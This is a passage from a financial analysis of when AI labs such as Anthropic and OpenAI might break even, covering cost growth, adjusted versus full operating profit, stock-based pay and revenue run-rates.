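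The saving from growth is smaller over longer periods. When Anderson and colleagues compared one four-year period with the next, overheads rose by 0.74 percent for each 1 percent of sales growth. The growth gap for overheads is therefore 26 percent of revenue growth by the four-year estimate, compared with 45 percent by the one-year estimate. One explanation is that managers put off hiring in a good year and catch up later. A forecaster who measures the gap over a single year may overestimate how quickly a company's margins will improve.

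By the same calculation, between the first and second quarters of 2026 Anthropic's costs other than compute rose by 0.57 percent for each 1 percent of revenue growth (in logarithms), and its compute expense rose by 0.56 percent. The figure for the other costs is very close to the average that Anderson and colleagues found. In the next quarter, the other costs rose by 1.10 percent for each 1 percent of revenue growth, or by only 0.33 percent without the donation charge, while compute rose by 1.49 percent. Apart from that charge, Anthropic's other costs have behaved like an ordinary company's overheads, but compute makes the company hard to forecast from older ones.

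Sticky costs would also hurt profits if revenue fell. By these estimates, a company whose sales fell by 20 percent would cut its overheads by less than 8 percent in the first year. *Sticky cost theory & Firm's Evolution* (2023) finds sticky costs only among companies in their introduction and expansion stages, where the labs are now. But *Cost Structure and Sticky Costs* argues that fixed costs distort the standard estimates, and that correcting for this distortion makes the results unstable.

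### Why AI labs may not behave like software companies

A software company can serve another customer at little extra cost, while a lab must pay for inference every time a customer uses its model. Sevilla and colleagues put the usual gross margin for software at 60 to 80 percent, well above the 43 percent that OpenAI's accounts imply for 2025.

A lower gross margin delays the first profit even if nothing else changes. Let a be the gross margin and F all other costs. The company breaks even when aR = F. If revenue grows at rate g and the other costs grow at rate h, lowering the gross margin from a₁ to a₂ delays break-even by

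ln(a₁/a₂) / (g − h)

OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025 and its research spending about 2.5-fold. If its other costs grew at the same rate as research, a gross margin of 43 percent instead of 80 percent would delay its first profit by about 21 months. The comparison with software still has some use despite a delay that long.

Amazon and Uber also show that a company doesn't need software margins to make a profit. Amazon's gross margin was about 25 percent in 2002, and Uber's was about 40 percent in 2023 before depreciation. Palantir's was about 80 percent, but it still took 20 years to make a profit. Sevilla and colleagues think gross margin is a better guide to long-run profits than current operating results, because marketing costs tend to grow more slowly than revenue. Anderson and colleagues' findings support this.

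A more serious difference is that labs have to keep retraining their models. Google's search engine needed constant improvement, but each version built on the last, and the company spent less than a tenth of its revenue on research in 2002. GPT-5 lasted four months as OpenAI's main model. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that loses value very quickly. None of the eight companies had to replace its main product several times a year at a cost greater than its revenue, so we can't tell from their history whether research will shrink as a share of a lab's sales.

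The labs are also much larger and have grown faster. Google's revenue in its first profitable year was $86 million, less than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the second quarter of 2026. According to Every, OpenAI gained more customers and sales in the two years after ChatGPT's launch than Google, Facebook, Uber and Airbnb together gained in their first two years. Size doesn't obviously make a profit more or less likely, but a lab this large may reach the limits of its market sooner after it starts selling. Any comparison therefore has to account for how quickly revenue growth slows at large companies.

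### Companies that never made a profit

The eight companies in the table are famous because nearly all of them succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose that of 100 start-ups, 30 make a profit within five years, 20 take longer and 50 fail. Someone who studies only the 50 survivors will find that 60 percent made a profit within five years, but the correct base rate for a new start-up is 30 percent.

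Such a sample leaves out companies like Webvan, an online grocer. Its revenue grew from about $13 million in 1999 to about $178 million in 2000, partly because it bought a competitor, while its net loss grew from about $145 million to about $453 million. If we estimate its costs roughly from those losses, its spending per dollar of revenue fell from about $11.90 to $3.50, which gives a growth gap of about 1.2 a year. The formula puts break-even in July 2001, the month Webvan filed for bankruptcy.

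The formula doesn't include cash, so it can't show whether a company will run out of money before it breaks even. Amazon went bankrupt in more than a quarter of Schwartz and Moon's simulations, although its survival looks inevitable now.

*Valuing Loss Firms* (Joos and Plesko, 2004) uses a much fuller sample of 217,085 annual results from American companies between 1971 and 2000, of which 30 percent were losses. If a company disappeared through bankruptcy or liquidation, Joos and Plesko counted it as not having recovered. They measured profit after interest and tax, which is closer to net profit than to operating profit.

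| Losses in a row, including the latest | Share that made a profit the next year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 28% |

Joos and Plesko then tested which characteristics predicted a recovery. Companies were more likely to recover if they were larger, had smaller losses relative to their assets or paid dividends, and less likely if they had a long run of losses. Sales growth had no significant effect in their main model, which counts against the expectation that fast growth brings profits. They suggest that fast sales growth may identify young companies that stay unprofitable for years. The model also excludes companies with less than five years of earlier data, and therefore those that recently listed on the stock market, which are the group most like the labs.

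The model predicted continued losses more accurately than recoveries. For the quarter of losses with the lowest estimated chance of a profit the next year, that chance averaged about 15 percent, and the model's predictions were right 83 percent of the time. For the quarter with the highest estimated chance, they were right only 51 percent of the time.

The companies with lasting losses spent heavily on research, and investors rewarded those that spent more. Their shares returned an average of 19 percent a year, but a few very successful companies raised that average, and the median return was −20 percent. Someone who remembers only the successes will be much too optimistic about the rest.

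These figures give a rough base rate for OpenAI, which has lost money for more than five years. If its chance of making a profit were 28 percent each year, it would have about a 62 percent chance of at least one profitable year in the next three. At 15 percent a year, the chance would be 39 percent. Neither figure is a good forecast by itself, because most companies in the sample were small, and few grew nearly as fast as OpenAI or could raise nearly as much from investors. On the other hand, few of them spent twice their revenue.

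### Which company each lab resembles

Anthropic resembles Google in how it first made a profit, but not in what followed. Zoom may be a closer match. In its first profitable year, Zoom's revenue rose 118 percent, its costs rose almost as fast, and its operating margin was only about 2 percent. Zoom stayed profitable, but the pandemic helped by quadrupling its revenue two years later. Anthropic can't count on similar help, so it could move between profit and loss for some time.

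OpenAI is harder to place because it is further from break-even than Google, Uber or Amazon was shortly before its first profit or main round of cost cuts. Even on adjusted figures, OpenAI spent $2.09 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.77 for Google in 2000, $1.61 for Uber in 2019 and $1.31 for Amazon in 2000. To break even at its current revenue, OpenAI would have to cut its costs by more than half. Uber cut its costs by 30 percent in 2020, but its revenue was falling too, and Amazon's costs fell by only 3 percent in 2001. OpenAI will therefore need much more revenue even if it restrains its spending as they did.

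The older companies are also a guide to how quickly OpenAI's cost ratio might fall. If the ratio improved as fast as Google's did between 2000 and 2002, OpenAI would break even in the fall of 2027. At Amazon's pace over the same two years, it would break even in late 2031, and at Uber's pace between 2019 and 2023, in the middle of 2032. If it followed Snowflake, whose costs grew slightly faster than its revenue in the year to January 2025, it would not break even at all. Google's pace seems the least likely of these, because Google's product cost little to run and improve.

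## Which costs are counted

These dates for OpenAI all start from an adjusted figure, and counting every cost would probably push them later. For a lab near break-even, the choice of which costs to count can also determine whether it has made a profit. In mid-September, *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told shareholders to expect another adjusted operating profit in the third quarter. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion that quarter, but before those adjustments it had an operating loss of $567 million.

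### Anthropic's results by each measure

The table gives the available results for Anthropic's only quarter with an operating profit and for the quarter after it.

| Measure | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin before training and platform fees | Above 80% (exact period unclear) | – |
| Adjusted operating profit | About $2.2 billion (19% of revenue) | $2.46 billion (15%) |
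| Operating profit or loss | $0.97 billion (8.4%) | −$0.57 billion (−3.3%) |
| Net loss | −$66.3 billion | −$23.3 billion |
| Cash flow from operations | $3.93 billion for the whole first half | – |

The adjusted margins come from Nolan. Adjusted profit rose by $300 million between the two quarters, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026). The second-quarter net loss comes from the title of Rijo's article on that quarter, and the third-quarter net loss from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

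The gross margin is the least certain entry. Dina takes it from the *Financial Times* and gives no period. The figure probably describes the first half or the second quarter, because the *Financial Times* report appeared before the third quarter ended and Kahn's estimate of the cost of serving customers implies a margin of about 85 percent for the first half.

The reported figure for even a single measure can change within days. In late October, Mowshowitz quoted a third-quarter adjusted margin of 11 percent from Bloomberg, but Anthropic reported 15 percent in its filing the next week. On about $17 billion of revenue, the difference is roughly $0.6 billion, more than the whole operating loss. The earlier figure may have been preliminary or may have excluded fewer costs.

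The next table subtracts the costs one at a time to show how much each kind matters. It covers the first half of 2026 and uses the expense lines from Franzen and Kahn's estimate of $2.4 billion for serving customers.

| Cost subtracted | Amount, $ billion | Left over, $ billion | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 16.29 | 100% |
| Compute for serving customers | 2.4 | 13.9 | 85% |
| All other compute | 6.5 | 7.3 | 45% |
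| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 | 4.2 | 26% |
| Staff | 3.15 | 1.0 | 6% |
| Everything else | 1.7 | −0.7 | −4% |

An analyst who counts all compute as a direct cost would therefore report a 45 percent gross margin for the same business, about half the figure in the September reports.

### How close both quarters were to break-even

A company with revenue R and costs C breaks even if its costs change by the proportion R/C − 1. For Anthropic's second quarter this is 11,555/10,581 − 1, so costs 9.2 percent higher would have erased the profit. In the third quarter, costs 3.2 percent lower would have erased the loss.

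The items that Anthropic leaves out of its adjusted profit are much larger than that. In the third quarter, pay in shares and the charge for matching employees' donations were 17 percent of total costs. Leaving out either one is enough to produce a profit:

| Costs left out of the third quarter | Result, $ million | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | −567 | −3.3% |
| Pay in shares | 503 | 3.0% |
| Donation matching | 1,393 | 8.2% |
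| Both | 2,463 | 14.5% |

The break-even date also depends on which costs are counted. Anthropic made an adjusted profit of $1.62 billion in the first half and about $2.2 billion in the second quarter alone, so it had an adjusted loss of about $0.6 billion in the first quarter. If revenue and adjusted costs changed smoothly from the middle of the first quarter to the middle of the second, revenue overtook adjusted costs around March 18, more than five weeks before it overtook total costs.

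Adjusted costs have stayed below revenue since then, but they are growing faster. The growth gap between the second and third quarters was about −0.05 on adjusted costs, compared with −0.12 on all costs. If the adjusted gap stayed at −0.05, Anthropic would start making an adjusted loss around May 2027. One quarter's gap is a poor basis for a forecast, but an adjusted profit gives only limited protection against a later loss if costs keep growing faster than revenue.

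### Pay in shares

According to Dina, Bloomberg described the costs that Anthropic excludes from adjusted profit as exceptional or one-time items. That description doesn't fit stock-based pay, which Anthropic records every quarter. This pay averaged about $1.1 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026 and was $1.07 billion in the third quarter.

The case for leaving out stock compensation is that it uses no cash and can't cause a company to miss a payment. Some investors also argue that subtracting it counts the same cost twice, because they already divide the company's value by a share count that includes employees' shares, which lowers the value per share. This is a fair point about shares that employees already have, but it doesn't cover the new awards that a company must make every year to keep its staff.

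Paying employees in shares costs a company's other owners about as much as paying in cash. Suppose a lab is worth $1 billion and has 100 million shares. It gives its employees 1 million new shares in place of $10 million of salary. The earlier owners now hold 100 million of 101 million shares, so their part of the company is worth about $990 million, or about $10 million less than before.

The recorded expense can understate this loss. Companies generally value an award on the day they grant it and spread that value over the years the employee must work to earn it. If the share price then rises tenfold, the owners give up ten times as much as the company records. Anthropic's value has risen so quickly that the understatement is probably large for its older awards.

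Anthropic's expense for pay in shares fell from 14 percent of revenue in the first half to 6 percent in the third quarter, but the expense may grow. EconoTimes reports that at the end of September Anthropic had yet to record $32.3 billion of expense for share awards. Spread evenly over four years, that would be about $2.0 billion a quarter, nearly twice the recent rate, before any new awards. Some start-ups also make awards that take effect only when the company lists on a stock exchange, and they record much of the accumulated cost at that point. If Anthropic made such awards, its November listing will add a large charge to the fourth quarter.

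### The donation-matching charge

Anthropic's third-quarter charge of $1.96 billion for matching employees' donations is about $370,000 for each of the roughly 5,300 employees it had in the first half. The charge used no cash, so Anthropic presumably matches the donations in shares.

Without the charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion and a margin of 8.2 percent, almost the same as in the second quarter. The second quarter may have included a similar charge, but it would have been small. Anthropic left $2.31 billion of costs out of its adjusted profit for the first half, and about $2.2 billion of that was pay in shares, which leaves only about $0.1 billion for donations. Even if all of those donations fell in the second quarter, that quarter's margin without them would have been about 9 percent, so most of the fall in the operating margin came from the larger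 charge in the third quarter.

The charge may recur, though. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic disclosed a large non-cash donation expense to prospective investors, and describes it as a glimpse of the wealth about to reach nonprofits. Such a charge may also partly explain why Anthropic's non-compute costs more than quadrupled in the second half of 2025.

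One argument for leaving the charge out is that it has nothing to do with the cost of developing or selling AI, and that Anthropic could have promised less. But the shares come from the other owners, and the program resembles pay in that it probably helps Anthropic recruit people who care about giving money away. A reasonable compromise is to spread the cost over a longer period. If Anthropic has one charge of this size each year, the average is $0.49 billion a quarter, and subtracting that instead of the full amount gives a third-quarter profit of about $0.9 billion.

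### Training

Training and research are the largest costs in dispute. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute that it didn't use to serve customers. Excluding all of it would turn the company's operating loss of $0.7 billion into a profit of $5.9 billion, or 36 percent of revenue.

Leaving out training costs makes sense for judging whether each sale is worth making. A lab with a high margin before training can hope to cover its research by selling more, but one with a negative margin would lose more money with every new customer. However, Anthropic could earn the $5.9 billion for only a short time if it stopped training, because customers would leave for better models.

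Another approach is to treat training as an investment. American accounting rules generally require companies to record research as an expense immediately, but to spread the cost of a server over the years they use it. A trained model, like a server, earns money after the lab has paid for it. Suppose Anthropic spread the cost of each quarter's research compute evenly over that quarter and the next. If 73 percent of its compute went to research in each quarter, as Kahn's estimate implies for the first half, research compute would cost about $4.1 billion in the second quarter and $7.2 billion in the third. The expense recorded in the third quarter would be the average of the two, $5.6 billion, and that quarter's operating loss would become a profit of about $1.0 billion.

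Spreading research costs over a model's useful life has a large effect on profit only because research spending is growing so quickly. If Anthropic spent the same amount every quarter, its profit would be the same either way. Spreading the costs also requires guessing how long a model will stay useful, and a lab that guessed too high could hide its losses for a while. Expensing the costs immediately is safer when competitors may overtake the product within months.

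### The reduced SpaceX fee

The second quarter also has a disputed item, the reduced fee that SpaceX reportedly charged for data-center capacity in May and June. If the discount was more than 39 percent, paying the full $2.5 billion for those months would have erased the $974 million profit.

But Anthropic didn't yet have all of the capacity, so part of the reduction wasn't a discount. Suppose it paid half of the full fee, or $1.25 billion, and received 80 percent of the capacity, which would normally have cost $2.0 billion. The real discount would then be $0.75 billion, and without it Anthropic would still have made a profit of about $0.2 billion.

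Anthropic did pay the lower fee, so its second-quarter profit is genuine, but it would be a mistake to forecast that the low fee will continue. At the full rate, the contract costs $3.75 billion a quarter, almost a third of second-quarter revenue. Anyone who knew the terms in June could have included the full rate in a third-quarter forecast.

### Changes in the value of convertible notes

In the third quarter, $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss came from the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to EconoTimes. Without that item, the net loss would have been about $1.4 billion. A year earlier, Anthropic had a quarterly net loss of $12.1 billion on revenue of $1.4 billion.

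Mowshowitz argues that these losses only reflect the company's rising value, and that the notes are effectively shares already. The opposing argument is that the note holders will receive shares worth far more than they paid, at the other owners' expense.

That transfer is real, but it is counted inconsistently in net profit. Suppose an investor lends the hypothetical lab $10 million through a note that converts into 1 percent of the company. If the lab's value rises from $1 billion to $6 billion, the note is worth $60 million, and the lab records an expense of $50 million. If the investor had instead bought 1 percent of the shares for $10 million, the lab would record no expense, although its other owners would be no better off.

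If the lab's value then fell by half because customers were leaving, its notes would lose $30 million of value. The lab would record that as a gain, which could give it a net profit even though its business was failing. These gains and losses stop once the notes become shares, so net profit should be more useful after that. Until then, it is the worst of these measures for estimating when a lab's sales will cover its costs.

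### Cash from operations

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cash flow from operations was $4.62 billion higher than its operating result. Share-based pay and donations made up half of the difference, and the rest came from interest, depreciation and the timing of payments, among other things. Franzen reports that Anthropic attributed part of the improvement in cash flow to when customers paid it and when it paid its suppliers.

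Early payment is useful to a company, but it moves cash from a later quarter to an earlier one without increasing the total. If customers pay $1 billion in June for services they will use in July, cash flow is $1 billion higher in the second quarter and $1 billion lower in the third than if they had paid in July.

Anthropic's equipment purchases are likely to worsen its cash flow. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half, because its cloud partners bought the chips. Tully says Anthropic now plans to buy some of the chips itself and equip data centers that other companies operate. Chips and related equipment account for about 80 percent of a data center's cost. If Anthropic bought $8 billion of chips and used them for four years, it would spend the cash at once but record a cost of only $0.5 billion a quarter. It could then make an operating profit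 while using up cash, the opposite of what happened in the first half.

### Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI

Labs also count the same costs differently. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) warns that booking the full price of sales through cloud platforms inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership expenses were 19 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If platform fees fall under that heading, as the name suggests, they were at most 19 percent of revenue. You and Bye put Anthropic's run-rate at $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August. Subtracting 19 percent from Anthropic's figure still leaves about $52 billion, so the accounting difference doesn't explain Anthropic's lead.

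Anthropic's method counts customers' full payments as revenue and the partners' share as a cost. This moves the ratio of costs to revenue closer to 1 but can't change the actual break-even date. On adjusted figures, OpenAI had costs of $20.9 billion and revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. If its partners kept another $1 billion of customers' payments, Anthropic's method would give costs of $21.9 billion and revenue of $11 billion. OpenAI's costs per dollar of revenue would fall from $2.09 to $1.99.

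A second problem is the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free, which Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI classes as marketing. OpenAI's 2025 cost of revenue was 57 cents per dollar of revenue. If all of that was inference for paying customers, and free users accounted for 40 percent of total inference, serving free users cost another 38 cents per dollar of revenue. Counting it as a direct cost would reduce the gross margin from 43 percent to about 5 percent. The true margin is probably somewhat higher, since the cost of revenue also includes costs other than inference.

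OpenAI can reasonably compare free use to a free sample because some free users later subscribe, but the comparison has become weaker since it began showing them ads. Those ads bring in revenue, so inference for the users who see them is a cost of earning it. Anthropic sells no ads and made 79 percent of its revenue from pay-per-use sales in the first nine months of 2026, so free users probably affect its gross margin much less. Comparing its margin of more than 80 percent with OpenAI's 43 percent is also misleading because Anthropic's figure leaves out platform fees. If all of Anthropic's sales, marketing and partnership spending were platform fees, its gross margin for the first half would be about 66 percent.

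Neither problem affects operating profit, which includes these costs wherever a lab records them. These problems also cannot explain the difference between the two labs' latest adjusted results, which were a profit of 15 percent of revenue for Anthropic and a loss of 109 percent for OpenAI.

### Choosing a measure for a forecast

Gross margin is a good measure of whether a lab could support itself by selling more of what it already has. It should be calculated after platform fees and the cost of serving free users, because a lab that sells through partners or shows ads can't avoid them. It can't be used alone to predict when a lab will first make an operating profit, because that also depends on how much the lab spends on research.

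The best measure of the risk that a lab will run out of money is its cash flow after equipment purchases, together with the cash it holds. Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, so an operating loss of $567 million did not threaten it.

An estimate of whether revenue is on course to cover costs should include training and stock-based pay, since a lab has to keep paying for both. Irregular charges are better left out of the growth rates and added back as a yearly average. Otherwise, a single charge can reverse the gap between revenue growth and cost growth, as one nearly did in Anthropic's third quarter.

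A forecast of whether a lab will report an operating profit in a particular quarter has to include every cost, and a yearly average isn't enough. Suppose a forecaster expects an operating profit of $1.4 billion before irregular charges, with a one-in-four chance of a $2 billion donation charge. The average result is a profit of $0.9 billion, but the lab would still have a one-in-four chance of reporting a loss, even if the forecast of its revenue and other costs were exactly right.

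## How long revenue can keep growing faster than costs

Besides counting the right costs, a forecaster has to judge how long revenue will keep outgrowing them. Revenue growth usually slows as a company gets larger. Combined revenue growth at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up until the summer of 2026, but the newest figures suggest it has since slowed a lot, especially at OpenAI.

### Growth up to August 2026

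You and Bye added the two labs' run-rates together, because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI.

| Date | Combined run-rate, $ billion | Annual growth rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2.1 | |
| Start of 2025 | 6.5 | 3.1-fold |
| Start of 2026 | 30 | 4.7-fold |
| August 2026 | 105 | 7.5-fold |

The last figure is probably a little too high. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* that OpenAI's part of it included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, though OpenAI had stopped receiving that money around April. You and Bye also noticed that growth might already be slowing within the year, since the combined run-rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

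You and Bye offer two interpretations of the acceleration. The first is that it may have been a temporary surge that began in late 2025, when coding agents became good enough for many more programmers to rely on them. ChatGPT's launch had a similar effect. OpenAI's revenue rose from about $28 million in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and then its growth slowed to threefold in 2024. If the coding surge ends the same way, they would expect growth to fall from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50 percent, and eventually to the 20 to 30 percent of a mature technology company.

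Alternatively, each large improvement in AI may bring its own surge in revenue. Agents that can complete big projects, or do office work other than programming, might find new buyers just as coding agents did. Rapid growth would still have to end, since if the two labs' revenue tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. But it could last long enough for both labs to become profitable.

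OpenAI's earlier history gives some support to each reading, because its revenue growth fell sharply after the ChatGPT surge but then held steady for 19 months. Epoch AI tested whether a single growth rate or two successive rates fitted the company's run-rate better, with a penalty for the more complicated model, and found that two rates did. Revenue grew at a rate of 13.8-fold a year from March to December 2023 and 3.2-fold a year from then until August 2025. Extending the second rate put OpenAI's run-rate above $20 billion by the end of 2025, which was about right.

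### Companies that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion

The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* reports that Epoch AI found only seven American companies in fifty years whose annual revenue rose from $10 billion to $100 billion within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and Google took ten. Others that reached $10 billion quickly, such as the vaccine maker Moderna, have yet to pass $40 billion. OpenAI was reportedly forecasting revenue of $100 billion by 2028 or 2029, up from $13 billion in 2025.

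Tenfold growth in seven years averages 39 percent a year. If a lab with an operating loss increased its revenue at that record pace, it would break even only if its costs grew more slowly. OpenAI's adjusted costs rose by about 24 percent in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

This base rate can't give a probability because it doesn't account for how many companies reached $10 billion and then failed to reach $100 billion. The labs have also grown much faster than any company in the sample. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, after $4.6 billion in all of 2025. The search is therefore better evidence that growth this fast is rare than evidence of when the labs' growth will stop.

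### Anthropic's slower summer

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent in the third quarter. Its run-rates show more precisely when the slowdown began. The first three figures below come from company announcements quoted by Willison, the July figure from You and Bye, and the last two from Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. The growth rates are approximate because Anthropic didn't give exact dates for every figure.

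| 2025–26 | Run-rate, $ billion | Average monthly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of December | 9 | |
| Early April | 30 | 46% |
| May | 47 | about 40% |
| End of July | 65 | about 14% |
| End of September | 71 | 4.5% |
| End of October | 81 | 14% |

Growth had already slowed by June, during Anthropic's best quarter. A forecaster who relied on booked revenue would not have noticed the slowdown until months later.

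Lower prices explain little of this. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by roughly $600 million. Adding that back raises growth from 47 percent to 52 percent, still far below 144 percent. Price cuts could matter more in future. According to Sacra, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, a fifth less than Opus 5. If Anthropic cut all its pay-per-use prices by a fifth and usage stayed the same, it would lose about $2.7 billion in revenue a quarter. Usage would have to rise 25 percent to make up the loss.

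The rise in October is the best evidence that the slowdown was partly temporary. Mowshowitz, who had blamed the slowdown on the season and on unpopular models, predicted in late October that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter. But Ehsan warns that Anthropic bases most of its run-rate on only 28 days of usage, so one strong month can raise the run-rate quickly.

Anthropic's booked revenue growth will probably slow again even if the recovery continues. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story published by KSL, cites sources who expected Anthropic's run-rate to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. If the run-rate was $81 billion in October, $90 billion in November and $100 billion in December, adding a twelfth of each figure gives quarterly revenue of about $22.6 billion, 33 percent more than in the third quarter.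 The same method gives $17.0 billion for the third quarter, almost exactly what Anthropic reported. Anthropic would then make an operating profit only if its costs rose by less than 29 percent, but they rose by about 65 percent in each of the previous two quarters.

### OpenAI's run-rate of $70 billion, then $50 billion

In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI's run-rate was nearing $70 billion. On October 8, the *Financial Times* put it at about $50 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) says the higher figure came from trying to count OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, which includes the full price of sales through cloud platforms. If so, customers were paying OpenAI's partners about $20 billion a year that OpenAI does not count as its own revenue. The difference doesn't seem to reflect any fall in sales, though some commentators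 took it as a sign that OpenAI's business was weaker than it had admitted.

Reports disagree about who produced the higher figure. KSL's article says OpenAI indicated it to investors. Dina cites a person who traced it to a single investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the run-rate had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September. OpenAI's run-rate was a little over $40 billion in mid-August, and 70 percent more than $40 billion is $68 billion. The investor may have applied the growth rate to the mid-August figure instead of the end-of-June one, but this is only a guess.

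The lower figure agrees with OpenAI's booked revenue. If the run-rate grew 70 percent to reach $50 billion, it started the quarter at about $29 billion. Smooth growth between those figures would bring in $9.7 billion over the quarter, close to the $10 billion OpenAI reported. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes the growth as a rebound after slower growth earlier.

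The newer figures are more worrying for OpenAI. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's revenue run-rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, around 20 percent below what it had expected. In October, OpenAI had told investors that the run-rate would reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, which would now require 40 percent growth in December. Forlini attributes the shortfall at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Insiders cited in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) say that customers have not increased their spending.

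OpenAI replied that its run-rate from business customers had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing rapidly. The reported doubling came before the plateau, so it doesn't address the concern.

A plateau would quickly change OpenAI's growth gap. Its revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion between the second and third quarters, while its loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Landymore's November article. If both loss figures leave out the same costs, total costs (revenue plus loss) rose from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, and the growth gap was 0.18. If that gap held, OpenAI would break even in about a year, nearly three years earlier than its average gap since 2025 implies.

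But if the run-rate stays at $50 billion, fourth-quarter revenue will be $12.5 billion, 25 percent more than in the third quarter, because the run-rate had already risen by the time the fourth quarter began. If costs keep rising by 24 percent a quarter, the growth gap will be close to zero in the fourth quarter and about −0.22 in the following quarter, when revenue will not grow.

The two labs' combined run-rate was about $131 billion at the end of October, 25 percent more than in August. At that pace, it would grow between 2.4-fold and 2.9-fold a year, slightly below the rate in 2024. This is consistent with the coding surge fading, but less than three months of data is too little to be sure. Some of the slowdown at each lab may also come from customers switching to the other. Sacra notes that many companies use both and move work between them when a new model comes out.

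### Spending by existing customers

Net revenue retention is the amount that a company's customers from a year ago spend now, as a percentage of what they spent then. If it is above 100 percent, revenue would grow even without new customers. In June, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140 percent, with an upper limit of 170 percent. Sacra reports that the actual figure was about 900 percent, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before.

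If that figure covers the same year in which Anthropic's total revenue rose about twelvefold, existing customers provided nearly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue. Their spending suggests that companies find more work for the models after they start using them, which is a reason to expect further growth.

Revenue from existing customers can't grow at this rate for long. A customer whose bill rose from $100,000 to $900,000 in a year would, at the same rate, pay $8.1 million the next year and $73 million the year after. The retention figure also covers the period of the coding surge, so it may fall quickly if that surge has ended.

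The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 also rose over the same year, from about 950 to more than 11,900, according to Ehsan. They paid an average of about $2.2 million each. The company has become less dependent on its largest customers. By Sacra's figures, the top five accounted for about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 but 21 percent in the third quarter.

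Little of this revenue is guaranteed. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than three months of revenue. It estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers who were violating its policies or terms, and it would lose those sales if it fully enforced them.

Companies were already worried about their AI bills in June. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies, from which the consulting firm Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent in the next quarter, so these worries had not stopped companies from spending more.

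### Break-even when growth fades

Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether growth stays constant or fades. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's revenue over the next year would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, and at least $193 billion if growth held steady at any of eight rates measured from Anthropic's accounts. The lower forecast already looks too pessimistic, because Anthropic's run-rate reached $81 billion two days after the forecast was published.

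The formula for the break-even date can allow for fading growth. Suppose the logarithmic growth rate of revenue starts at g₀ and shrinks by the same proportion each year, so that after t years it is g₀·exp(−kt). Adding up this growth over time gives

ln(R/R₀) = (g₀/k)(1 − exp(−kt))

Costs keep growing at the constant rate h. The company breaks even when revenue has gained enough on costs to make up for the starting cost ratio:

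(g₀/k)(1 − exp(−kt)) − ht = ln(C₀/R₀)

The left side rises only while revenue grows faster than costs. It peaks at t = ln(g₀/h)/k, when the two growth rates are equal, and its value there is

(g₀ − h)/k − (h/k)·ln(g₀/h)

If ln(C₀/R₀) is larger than this, the company never breaks even.

With g₀ = 1.26, k = 0.5 and h = 0.7 per year, revenue grows at an initial rate of 3.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, and costs double every year. Revenue multiplies by 2.7 in the first year, 1.8 in the second, 1.44 in the third and 1.25 in the fourth, which is close to the slowdown that You and Bye describe. Revenue stops gaining on costs after about 14 months. By then the logarithm of revenue has risen by 1.12 and that of costs by 0.823, a difference of 0.297, which means revenue has grown by a factor of exp(0.297), or about 1.35, relative to costs. So the company can break even only if its costs start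 below about $1.35 per dollar of revenue.

| Starting costs per $1 of revenue | Break-even if growth stays constant | Break-even if growth fades | Costs overtake revenue again |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 2 months | 2 months | 28 months |
| $1.20 | 4 months | 5 months | 25 months |
| $1.30 | 6 months | 9 months | 20 months |
| $1.50 | 9 months | Never | |
| $2.09 | 16 months | Never | |

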